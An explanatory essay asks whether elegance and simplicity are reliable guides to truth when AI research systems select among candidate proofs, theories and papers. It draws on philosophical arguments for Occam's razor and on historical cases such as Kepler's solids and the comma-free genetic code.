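# Elegance as a guide to truth in AI research

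## What counts as elegance, and how does AI research come to be selected for it?

Scientists and mathematicians call a result elegant when it has qualities that experts find attractive, such as economy, symmetry, unity and a sense of inevitability. Many have also taken elegance as a guide to truth. Ivanova, in *Aesthetic Values in Science*, quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who held that great beauty justifies confidence in a theory even if it does not yet agree with observation. AI systems now propose theories, prove theorems and write papers, and they produce far more candidates than people can examine. Much therefore depends on the score used to select which ones to keep. That score often favours results that look simple, beautiful or promising, and it is unclear whether this leads to truth or to persuasive error.

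*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects in this way on a narrow task. It uses a language model trained to shorten long machine-written proofs. In the last rounds of one experiment, the model wrote 1,024 candidate rewrites of each proof. Lean, a program that checks each step of a formally written proof, rejected the invalid ones. The system kept the shortest valid rewrite and used it as the starting point for the next round. After eight rounds, the average length of proofs from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, had fallen from 334 to 75 tokens (the small units into which a program splits text).

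In a run with 64 rewrites per proof, 4,564 of the 12,416 rewrites of miniF2F proofs failed Lean's check, as did 3,512 of the 4,800 rewrites for harder problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Without Lean, the same procedure would keep the shortest candidate even if it was invalid.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) rated language models on the style of their solutions to 382 competition problems, using criteria such as conciseness and how little calculation a proof needs. At first they compared only correct solutions. Including incorrect ones lowered the ratings of the five most accurate models in 18 of 20 cases and raised those of the other eight in 26 of 32. Step-3.5-Flash, which had solved only 34% of the problems, then ranked first for avoiding calculation, because its wrong solutions often consisted of very high-level arguments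 that did not hold.

*Simplicity* is a property that a program can compute, such as token count, the number of free parameters in a formula, or the length of a description in a fixed language. It is at most one part of *elegance*. A result is *sound* if it is true and the argument or evidence offered supports it. *Appeal* is the score a reviewer gives a result on reading it, and it may or may not track soundness.

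### Statements, proofs and presentation

People call different kinds of things elegant. A statement or theory can be elegant, as many find the equation $e^{i\pi} = -1$. So can the proof of a statement or the argument for a theory. Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, compare mathematical objects to a landscape, theorems to photographs of it and proofs to the camera lenses, and assign each its own sort of beauty. The presentation can also be elegant, including the order of the steps, the notation, the prose and the figures. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that elegance belonged almost entirely to presentation and had little to do with content.

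The distinction between a statement, its proof and its presentation matters because correctness applies to each differently. A statement is true or false, while a proof is valid or invalid, and an invalid proof can still reach a true conclusion. A presentation is neither true nor false, and a skilled writer can present almost anything well.

In practice, readers let one judgement influence another. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, recount a survey in which David Wells asked sixty-eight mathematicians to rate the beauty of twenty-four theorems, printed without proofs. Some gave a lower rating to a theorem about writing primes as sums of two squares because they knew of no simple proof of it. Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, describe a later experiment by Inglis and Aberdein in which pure mathematicians gave a proof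 higher aesthetic ratings when told that it came from a book of famously beautiful proofs.

### Beauty without simplicity

Mathematicians' ratings of elegance and simplicity were only weakly correlated in a study by Inglis and Aberdein, although equating the two is the easiest way to make elegance measurable and the mathematician Michael Atiyah called them more or less synonymous. In the study, 255 mathematicians, from doctoral students to faculty, each thought of one proof they had recently read or refereed and rated on a five-point scale how accurately each of eighty adjectives described it. "Beautiful" and "elegant" had the highest correlation of any pair, at .75. "Elegant" and "simple" correlated at only .15, and "beautiful" and "simple" at .08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

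A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, sorted the adjectives into four independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Elegant" fell under aesthetics and "simple" at the low end of intricacy, so a simple proof may or may not be beautiful.

The same data also provide less direct evidence about soundness. "Beautiful" correlated at .22 with "rigorous" and at .21 with "accurate". These correlations are weak, but the sample may understate them because most proofs that mathematicians read in books and papers are already correct, so they vary little in soundness. The participants also volunteered, and the study measured how mathematicians use words rather than the properties of the proofs themselves.

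Inglis and Aberdein suspect that so many mathematicians say beauty is simplicity because simple things are easier to recall. A mathematician who tries to think of a beautiful proof will therefore tend to think of a simple one. They add that people are generally poor at reporting the causes of their own judgements. The historian of mathematics Viktor Blåsjö takes nearly the opposite view of such testimony. His survey *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers on Mathematical Beauty* argues that mathematicians have no stake in the philosophical dispute and that their word on beauty deserves more trust than the philosophers'.

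Blåsjö (2012), in *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History*, equates beauty with what he calls cognisability, meaning that the mind grasps a beautiful proof as a whole and still sees the role of every detail. An ugly proof works by calculation, enumeration of cases, trial and error or ad hoc steps, so the reader can check each line without seeing where the argument is going. This definition does not depend on length, so a one-line command that sets a computer checking ten thousand cases is short but ugly. Petrov and colleagues also found that conciseness and ease of following do not always match. Kimi K2.5 wrote the third most concise proofs of fifteen models and came close to last on how easy they were to follow, although the models differed little on that measure.

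Evidence from students gives some reason to doubt that cognisability helps readers catch mistakes. Kinnear and Inglis had 146 undergraduates read Georg Cantor's proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be put in a list, a standard example of beautiful mathematics. The students rated the proof's aesthetic qualities and their own understanding of it, then took a comprehension test and wrote a summary. Aesthetic ratings correlated at .24 with how well the students thought they understood the proof, at .06 with their test scores and at −.02 with the quality of their summaries. The study covered only one proof and one second-year course, and experts may well judge their own understanding better. Still, the ratings were more closely related to the feeling of understanding than to measured understanding, and an unsound argument can also produce that feeling.

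Experts also disagree about which proofs are elegant. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein showed a single proof to a group of mathematicians and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics and its precision. For a system to keep "the most elegant result", someone must therefore decide whose sense of elegance it uses or substitute a measurable proxy.

### Where selection happens

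An automated research system is a program that combines calls to language models with tools for running code and searching the literature, to carry a project from idea to paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best known, The AI Scientist, which works on machine learning. It first builds an archive of ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs code for the experiments, drafts the manuscript section by section, and passes the result to an automated reviewer. A run takes from several hours to more than fifteen. Selection for elegance can enter such a system, or the models inside it, at three points.

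One is a complexity penalty in a search. Symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula that fits data, usually ranks each formula by a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{complexity}$$

Each formula's score is its error plus λ times its complexity, where the designer chooses λ and a lower score is better. An extra term is kept only if it cuts the error by more than λ times the complexity it adds. The proof-shortening loop is an extreme case, because Lean checks that each proof is valid and only length remains to be minimised.

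A reward during training acts earlier, by changing what the model produces. Gu and colleagues also trained their model by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction by which it shortened a proof, or zero if Lean rejected the result. On miniF2F, this raised the average shortening in a single attempt from 49% to 64%, but the best of 32 attempts got slightly worse because the attempts had become more alike. Lean could check the shortened proofs, but research ideas have no such checker. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that idea generators usually learn from quick proxies such as novelty, clarity and feasibility. Some developers now train models on a learned form of scientific taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has carried them out. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li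 and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from citation counts.

Research is last selected when reviewers, human or machine, judge it, but The AI Scientist makes such judgments well before the paper is finished. One version scores each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness. In another, a language model chooses which experiments to develop further, partly by the quality of their plots, and at the end of each stage a model picks the most promising branch and drops the rest. The automated reviewer then scores the manuscript for soundness, presentation and contribution. Even the soundness score is a measure of appeal, since the reviewer assigns it from reading the paper.

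Yamada and colleagues validated this reviewer against the decisions of a major conference, which measures its agreement with other readers. On papers from 2025, it matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy, at 66%, but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an experiment at a different conference, was 17%. The team also filtered the outputs by hand at each stage before sending three manuscripts to a workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

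Systems differ considerably in what happens after the verdict. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human collaborators tested hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist in the laboratory, while AI reviewers checked the papers from another system, ScientistTwo, and people scored only some of them.

### A reason to pursue and a reason to believe

A researcher can use elegance to decide what to work on, or to decide what is true. Ivanova distinguishes three roles for beauty. It can motivate research, serve as a heuristic for choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well, or, more ambitiously, count as a sign of truth. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something like the heuristic role when he compared aesthetic sensibility to a "delicate sieve" that picks out a few promising combinations from the many the mind produces. Dirac confidently treated beauty as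 a sign of truth.

Using elegance to choose which ideas to pursue calls for a lower standard than using it to decide which to believe. An idea with one chance in ten of being right can be worth a week's work if success would matter and a test is available, but those odds don't justify publishing it as a finding. When a decisive test follows, elegance only affects the order in which researchers test candidates, so a poor sense of elegance wastes effort without adding false results. If nobody runs the test, researchers drift from pursuing an idea because it is elegant to believing it for the same reason. Ivanova notes that this already happens in string theory and cosmology, where physicists appeal to aesthetic considerations when they lack data.

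The appeal of a research idea needs checking against outcomes, even when it is used only to decide what to pursue. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) summarises a large comparison in which judges rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. When researchers carried the ideas out, the language models' advantage disappeared.

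### Elegance as evidence

Whether elegance gives a reason to believe is in the end a question about frequencies, and probability theory supplies the rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds are the number of true results divided by the number of false ones, first among all results and then among the elegant ones. The likelihood ratio is the share of true results that are elegant divided by the share of false results that are elegant.

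Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are true, and that 60% of the true candidates look elegant but only 20% of the false ones do. Then 60 true candidates and 180 false ones look elegant. Elegance is evidence of truth here, because it raises the chance that a candidate is true from 10% to 25%, but three out of four elegant candidates are still false. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true candidates that look elegant divided by the share of false ones that do. In this example it is 3. If 60% of the false candidates also looked elegant, the ratio would be 1 and elegance would carry no information. If 80% did, the ratio would be below 1, and an elegant candidate would have less than an 8% chance of being true.

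A list of beautiful theories that turned out true cannot settle whether elegance is a guide to truth, because it leaves out the beautiful theories that failed. Some formal arguments for simplicity avoid counting successes and failures by giving simpler hypotheses higher prior odds, before any data come in.

A system that keeps only the most elegant of a thousand candidates depends on the ratio at the very top of the scale, which may differ from the ratio for results that are merely neat. For example, when Petrov and colleagues asked models for shorter proofs, a mild request lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in the median model and a strong one by 10.9, because the models began to skip steps that the argument needed. The ratio also depends on where the candidates come from. A ratio calculated from theories that physicists worked out by hand may not hold for a model trained to please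 reviewers, since such training can raise the share of false results that look elegant.

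## Why would a simpler theory be more likely to be true?

Different theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest of them. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, explains why this preference, known as Occam's razor, is hard to justify. An instrument has to respond to whatever it measures, but the razor picks the simple theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so it seems no more informative than a thermometer stuck on one reading. Simple theories are easier to test and explain more, but those advantages don't justify the razor either, because a complex truth would not have them.

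Four well-known arguments for Occam's razor don't rely on counting how many simple theories have turned out to be true. They use different measures of simplicity, and only the Bayesian argument is directly about the probability that a theory is true.

### Fewer parameters and better predictions

Suppose a researcher has twenty noisy measurements and wants a curve that predicts new ones. A polynomial with twenty adjustable coefficients can pass through every point, while a straight line has only two and will miss most of them. The polynomial usually predicts worse because its coefficients reflect the noise in these measurements as well as the underlying pattern, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

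In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a correction it calls for. His criterion gives each model the score

$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting parameters}) - n$$

where *n* is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. The first term, the log-likelihood, measures fit. Fitting a parameter to a large sample raises the log-likelihood of that sample by half a unit on average, compared with the parameter's ideal value, and lowers the log-likelihood of a fresh sample by the same amount. The fit therefore overstates predictive accuracy by about one unit per parameter, and subtracting *n* removes the excess.

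Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that this was a revelation to philosophers of science when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober wrote about it in 1994. The philosophers had thought of simplicity as an obscure notion that takes insight to apply, but this rule was mechanical, and its penalty for complexity followed from the aim of predicting well.

But a theory that predicts well may still be false. Kelly points out that even a researcher who was given the true theory might predict better with a simpler, false one, because a small sample is not enough to estimate all the true theory's parameters accurately. More data does not remove this difference between predicting well and finding the truth. If a coin is fair, Akaike's criterion still selects a model with an adjustable bias in about 16% of long experiments, however many tosses they contain. This barely affects predictions,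 since the estimated bias will be very close to one half, but anyone who wants to know whether the coin is fair gets the wrong answer.

### Probability spread over more possibilities

The Bayesian argument compares how probable each theory made the data. If a theory has adjustable parameters, the calculation averages this probability over all the values they might take, weighting each value by how plausible it was beforehand. Statisticians call the result the theory's *evidence*. A flexible theory allows for many outcomes, so it cannot give a high probability to any one of them.

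For example, two models could describe a coin tossed 100 times. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible, so every number of heads from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Evidence for the fair coin | Evidence for the unknown bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | fair coin ahead by 8 to 1 |
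| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | fair coin ahead by 1.1 to 1 |
| 70 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | unknown bias ahead by about 430 to 1 |

A bias of exactly 0.6 would make 60 heads 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. The flexible model still does slightly worse than the fair coin, because it averages over all the biases it allows, including ones such as 0.1 and 0.9, under which 60 heads would almost never occur. The penalty for complexity comes from this averaging alone. This penalty is stricter here than Akaike's, which favours the adjustable bias at 58, 59 and 60 heads, where the evidence still favours the fair coin.

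Kelly reduces the argument to its simplest form to show where he thinks it goes wrong. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in ten incompatible ways. Each theory starts with a probability of one half, so each version of the complex theory gets one twentieth. The data then rule out nine of the ten versions. The simple theory is now ten times as probable as the surviving version of the complex one. Both explain the data equally well, so the difference comes entirely from their starting probabilities. If all eleven possibilities had started equal, the simple theory and the surviving version would now be equally probable. Treating the two *theories* equally means favouring the simple theory over each *version* of the complex one, and Kelly concludes that the argument assumes the bias it was meant to justify.

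The coin example is open to the same objection. If the second model allows only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, its evidence for 60 heads rises to about 0.025, more than twice that of the fair coin. The model still has one parameter, so the result depends on which biases were plausible beforehand. People know enough about how mints make coins to judge that, but there may be no such knowledge for a new theory in physics.

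### Few short descriptions

*Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) gives an argument that needs no prior probabilities. It studies programs that learn a rule for classifying things, such as emails into spam and not spam, from correctly labelled examples. The examples are a random sample from the same source as the cases the rule will later be applied to. Each rule has a description *k* bits long in some fixed language.

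The basic bound takes three steps. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, of fitting *m* independent examples by luck. There are at most $2^k$ rules of *k* bits, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most $2^k e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this chance equal to a small accepted risk δ and solving for ε gives

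$$\varepsilon = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every *k*-bit rule that fits all *m* examples has an error rate of at most ε. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.04 for a 50-bit rule and 0.35 for a 500-bit rule. The longer rule would need about 8,700 examples to reduce ε to 0.04.

Finding the shortest rule can be computationally intractable, but the 1987 result doesn't require a program to do so. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) explains that the rule can be considerably longer than the shortest one, and can even grow with the number of examples, as long as its length grows more slowly than that number. A program that only memorised its examples would break this condition.

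The proof relies only on short rules being few, not on their being simple. To illustrate this, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, numbers all possible rules and makes a deliberately absurd selection, considering only those whose number is $p^{p^p}$ for some prime *p* no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long. But with 1,000 examples there are only 168 of them, so if one fits every example, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, which is a stronger guarantee than the 50-bit rule gets.

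In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two ideas that people confuse. He accepted that simple models are worth having because people can understand them. But he rejected, as a general principle, the idea that when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will be more accurate on new data. Part of his evidence was that combining many models into one larger model often improves accuracy.

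Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the 1987 theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more credible, but they defend its usefulness. A short list of rules helps only if one of them is close to the truth, and nobody would expect that of Shalizi's list without some special reason. A researcher who knows nothing about the answer can start with the shortest rules and work upwards, and will eventually reach any rule the language can express. Length is a convenient way to order the search because it has a natural starting point at zero and there are few short rules to try.

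### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own argument is about how a researcher reaches the truth. Suppose a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many there will be or when the last will come. A researcher has to state the total and must eventually settle on the right number.

A researcher who follows the razor reports the number of particles seen so far. After two particles she answers "two", and if a third appears she changes to "three". Each new particle can force her to change her mind at most once. A bolder colleague who has also seen two particles answers "three". If no third particle appears for long enough, he has to go back to "two", because otherwise he would never reach the truth in a world with only two particles. The third particle may then appear and force him back to "three", so that he has changed his mind twice and she has changed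 hers only once.

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, turned this into a theorem. In place of particles he considers "effects", such as the terms of a polynomial law, which may take arbitrarily long to detect but never show up unless they are real. He judges a method by how many wrong answers it gives, how often it retracts an answer and how late the retractions come, and compares methods by their worst case among worlds with the same number of effects still to be found. Among the methods that eventually reach the truth, the efficient ones are exactly those that choose only the simplest answer compatible with the data and keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. They may suspend judgement before choosing. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extended the result to methods that involve chance.

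This argument does not assume that the world is simple. Kelly acknowledges that following the razor is not always the better strategy. The bold colleague may be lucky and see the third particle at once. The razor can also do worse on average. Suppose the question is whether any effect will ever appear, and someone bets on "yes" but plans to switch to "no" if none has appeared by a certain time. If the chance that an effect appears by then is more than one half, the bettor can expect fewer retractions than a follower of the razor.

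Fitzpatrick (2013) raises a more basic objection in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, that the theorem gives no reason for confidence in what the chosen theory claims about the world. For example, knowing that "two" is the efficient answer today doesn't help an engineer whose equipment would fail if a third particle arrived tomorrow. In his notes on *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi finds some of the definitions in such theorems less than compelling, including those of "complexity" and "faster", though he expects that this can be fixed. Even with better definitions, the theorem would support preferring simpler theories over a long inquiry, but it would give little reason to trust any single result along the way.

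### Which language?

Counting a theory's bits or parameters requires a language to write it in. A formula that is short in one notation may be long in another, but changing the notation does not affect whether the formula is true.

The most ambitious attempt to get around this goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. He proposed to treat hypotheses as computer programs and to give a program of length ℓ a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The weights still depend on the programming language, but only up to a point. If $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the data *x* in language *U*, then for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*

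$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

The constant *c* is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It does not depend on *x*, so it hardly matters for very long data.

The choice of language can matter a great deal when data are limited. With a translator of only 100 bits, the weights that two languages give the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Kelly adds that *c* has no upper limit across languages, so one can always construct a language that reverses a particular ranking of theories. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Sven Neth. The reply to the objection about language works only for Solomonoff's exact weights, but no program can compute these, so practical predictions need approximations.

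Which pattern is simplest also depends on the language in which the data are reported. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Suppose every emerald observed before that date is green. A program that extends the simplest pattern in its input will predict green after the date if the reports read "green, green, green", but if they read "grue, grue, grue", it will predict grue, which by then means blue.

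A rule's description length depends on the language used to write it, but Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the guarantees based on description length hold for any language the researcher chooses without looking at the data. Suppose a 500-bit rule fits 1,000 examples, so that its error limit is 0.35. After seeing the data, a researcher could invent a language in which the same rule takes one bit. The formula would then give a limit of 0.004, but the guarantee would be worthless, because for any data someone could invent a language that makes a fitting rule short. If the researcher had chosen that language beforehand, the limit would be valid, and it would have been remarkable for the one-bit rule to fit.

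Sterkenburg also describes a measure that does not depend on notation, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have a lower VC dimension than quadratic curves. Rules based on the sine function, $\sin(\alpha x)$, look simple and have only one parameter, α. Yet their VC dimension is infinite, because with a suitable α they can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of cases. A good fit by such a rule is therefore no evidence that it will predict well. However, the VC dimension is a property of a whole class of rules, so it does not measure the simplicity of an individual theory.

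### Is the world simple?

A language chosen in advance can still be a bad one. In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing* (1990), Wolpert noted that nobody had proved the razor in full generality from first principles. The "no free lunch" theorems that he and others later developed show that nobody will, because all learning methods predict unseen cases equally badly when averaged over every possible truth with equal weight.

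Suppose eight objects are each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen seven of them, all labelled 0. The simplest guess is that the eighth is also 0. Of the 256 possible labellings, two fit the data, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all labellings are equally probable, the simple guess has a 50% chance of being right, the same as the opposite guess.

The razor may still work in practice despite the theorem, because we need not give all labellings equal weight, and the data people care about are usually far from random. Sterkenburg notes that neural networks often predict well although they can fit almost anything and have no explicit penalty for complexity, which seems to make the razor irrelevant to their success. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, however, such networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. This bias helps them on structured data, but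 they do no better than chance on the great majority of yes-or-no functions, which have no short description. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that the open question is why the data we care about are so simple.

Sober, whose work with Forster did much to make simplicity respectable, thinks that it counts as evidence only given background assumptions about the subject. The apparent exceptions are narrow. In *Parsimony*, Sober compares a theory that names A as a cause of some effect with one that names both A and B. If A and B are independent, the first is more probable by the axioms of probability alone. But the first theory leaves open whether B is present, and the axioms alone don't favor a theory that *denies* B. If B has a 90% chance of being present, "A without B" is one-ninth as probable as "A and B", even though it has fewer causes. Norton goes further and regards talk of simplicity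 as a stand-in for specific facts about the domain. He thinks short descriptions guide us to the truth only if someone has chosen a language in which true statements are short.

Sterkenburg accepts much of this but thinks that one reason for preferring simplicity survives even when nobody knows whether the truth is simple. Suppose a researcher arranges 100 classes of rules by VC dimension, from 1 to 100, and penalizes later classes by demanding a better fit from their rules. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the guaranteed limit on how far her error exceeds that rule's is a little over half of what it would be without the penalty. If the best rule is in the last class, the limit is only about 2% higher, so the possible improvement is much larger than the possible loss. A poor fit, or a chosen rule from far down the list, also suggests to her that the ordering did not suit the problem.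 This is a good reason to penalize complexity, though it does not make any particular simple theory probable.

### What is left for felt beauty

These arguments support simplicity when researchers measure it in a language they fixed before seeing the data. Some of what people call beauty can meet that condition. Bloem-Reddy's example in *Beauty in Machine Learning* is symmetry. A designer can require an image classifier to treat an animal the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This rules out a huge number of possible classifiers in advance, and if the requirement matches reality, it improves predictions without making the classifier fit the data less well.

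The bound of Blumer and colleagues is harder to apply to an expert's sense that a finished result is beautiful. The bound depends on the number of candidates, so we would need to know how many other results the same expert would have found equally beautiful. Suppose it is one in ten, and that the expert's taste was settled beforehand. Beauty then shortens the list by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. For the 500-bit rule with 1,000 examples, this lowers the limit on error from 0.350 to 0.347. Taste would have to be far more selective to lower it much further. If the expert's taste adapts to whatever result turns up, even this small gain disappears.

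Bloem-Reddy adds that even when simplicity is measured, the guarantees hold only while new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the source changes, the error can be arbitrarily large. He therefore sees beauty as a reason to pursue an idea, but not as the main reason to believe it.

Felt beauty could still be evidence of truth in one way. A physicist who has worked with successful theories for decades may come to find certain forms natural, much as a good code gives short words to common messages. Her taste would then act as a language fixed in advance that reflects real knowledge of the field. It would deserve trust for the reason Sober gives, and only on problems like the ones she developed it on. We would have to check the historical record to see whether scientists' taste has been this good.

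## How reliable has beauty been as a guide in physics and biology?

Theories fall into four groups, depending on whether people found them beautiful or ugly and whether they turned out right or wrong. Scientists who trust beauty as a guide usually cite beautiful theories that turned out right, and their critics cite beautiful theories that turned out wrong. Measuring how well beauty predicts whether a theory is right also requires examples of ugly theories, which are harder to find.

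### Beautiful and right

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, is the favourite example. It derives gravity from a few principles, chiefly that someone in a small closed room cannot tell the pull of gravity from steady acceleration. The theory explained a drift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not. It also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse supported Einstein's figure. Butterfield (2019), in *Lost in Math?*, mentions that the theory also held for a pulsar orbiting another star, in gravitational fields 10,000 times stronger than those of the solar system tests.

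General relativity is beautiful but not simple in any obvious sense. It replaced Newton's inverse-square law with a system of coupled nonlinear differential equations, as Branahl (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*.

Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron is short and beautiful. He wanted an equation that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity, and the result also gave the electron's spin, which he had not assumed. But it had extra solutions with negative energy that seemed to make no sense. Dirac first tried to connect them with the proton, which is about 1,800 times too heavy. In 1931 he proposed instead that they implied an unknown particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in cosmic rays the next year.

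The best-known example in biology is the double helix of DNA. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, quotes James Watson's recollection that Rosalind Franklin accepted the structure as "too pretty not to be true". Franklin could also compare the structure with her own X-ray measurements, so its prettiness was not her only evidence.

### Beautiful and wrong

| Theory | What people admired | What it implied | What happened |
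|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Kepler's nested solids, 1596 | The five regular solids fit between the spheres of the six known planets | Exactly six planets, with spacing fixed by geometry | The spacing fit only roughly, and William Herschel found a seventh planet in 1781 |
| Lord Kelvin's vortex atoms, 1867 | Every atom is a knotted whirl in one perfect fluid, the ether | The type of knot explains each element's properties | Nobody managed to derive those properties, and physicists gave up the ether |
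| The steady-state universe, 1948 | The universe looks the same at all times as well as from all places | Distant regions, which we see as they were long ago, resemble nearby ones | Astronomers counted too many faint radio sources, and in 1965 found radiation left over from a hot early universe |
| Minimal SU(5), 1974 | A single symmetry unites three forces and explains why the charges of proton and electron cancel exactly | Protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years | Detectors have seen no decays, and the lower limit now exceeds 10³⁴ years |

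Kepler's cube, for example, puts Jupiter at 0.577 of Saturn's distance from the Sun, but the true figure is 0.545. His dodecahedron puts the Earth at 0.795 of Mars's distance, but the true figure is 0.656. He reduced such errors by making each sphere thick enough to hold a planet's varying distance from the Sun. He never gave up the scheme, and published it again in 1621, long after his own work had shown that planets move in ellipses. Butterfield, taking up an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, notes that we now regard the spacing that Kepler's beautiful scheme was meant to explain as an accident of how the solar system formed, not the result of a law of nature.

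The vortex atom survived for decades because it made no sharp predictions. In 1883 the physicist Oliver Lodge admitted that nobody had proved the theory but, as McAllister quotes him, thought it so beautiful that "it deserves to be true". By contrast, physicists decisively tested minimal SU(5), which predicts that protons decay, within about ten years. A few thousand tonnes of water contain some 10³³ protons, so if the average lifetime were 10³¹ years, about a hundred of them would decay each year. Physicists built detectors of that size underground and saw no decays. Beauty did little harm in this case because it only helped them choose which theory to test.

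### A code with exactly twenty words

Research on the genetic code produced the clearest case of a beautiful idea that seemed to fit the facts too well to be wrong. Cells build proteins from about twenty kinds of amino acid, following instructions carried by RNA, the working copy of DNA. These instructions are written in four chemical letters, or bases (A, C, G and U). Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, which is too few, and triplets give 64, which seemed too many. In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) offered a reason why only twenty of the triplets would be used.

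They started from the problem of where to begin reading. A chain of bases has no commas, so a cell that started one base late would read entirely different triplets. Crick and his colleagues supposed that some triplets stand for amino acids and the rest are nonsense, and that any triplet read out of step is always nonsense. The cell could then find the right triplets without a marked starting point. This requirement limits the number of meaningful triplets in two steps:

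1. AAA cannot have a meaning, because in AAAAAA a cell could also read AAA one base late. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. If AGU has a meaning, then GUA and UAG cannot, because both appear out of step in AGUAGU. The 60 triplets form 20 such groups of rotations, and at most one triplet from each group can have a meaning.

The limit is therefore 20, and the note also shows that a code can reach it. With the bases numbered from 1 to 4, this code allows a triplet only if its middle number is larger than the first and at least as large as the third. There are 2 such triplets with 2 in the middle, 6 with 3 and 12 with 4, for a total of 20. A cell that starts one base late reads a triplet whose middle number is no larger than its first, and a cell that starts two bases late reads one whose last number is larger than its middle one. The rule forbids both. Such a limit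 can't always be reached. If the code used pairs of bases instead of triplets, the same counting would give a limit of six, but no such code has more than five meaningful pairs.

When they published the comma-free code in 1957, its inventors wrote that their assumptions were "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in it". According to Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, the code still dominated thinking for years, and experimenters kept looking for agreement with it.

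Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) tested an artificial RNA made only of U. They ground up bacteria, destroyed the natural DNA so that protein production stopped, and added their RNA with radioactive phenylalanine, one of the amino acids. This produced 39,800 radioactive decays per minute per milligram of protein, against 40 to 60 without the artificial RNA (ChemistryViews). The only triplet in that RNA is UUU, so UUU stands for phenylalanine, and the comma-free code was wrong because it had no place for UUU. By 1966 biochemists had worked out the real code, in which 61 triplets stand for amino acids and three mean "stop". Cells do mark where reading begins, a possibility that the 1956 note had mentioned and set aside for lack of evidence either way.

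The match with 20 was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because other schemes produced the same number. The physicist George Gamow had earlier proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps between four bases of DNA. Two of the four bases must form one of DNA's two natural pairs, and the other two can be any of ten combinations, which makes 20 kinds of gap. By 1955 Gamow and Martynas Yčas had another scheme, in which the order of the bases in a triplet did not matter, and four bases give exactly 20 unordered triplets. The three schemes contradict one another, and all were wrong. When ingenious people search for a rule that yields a known number, some will find one even if it is false.

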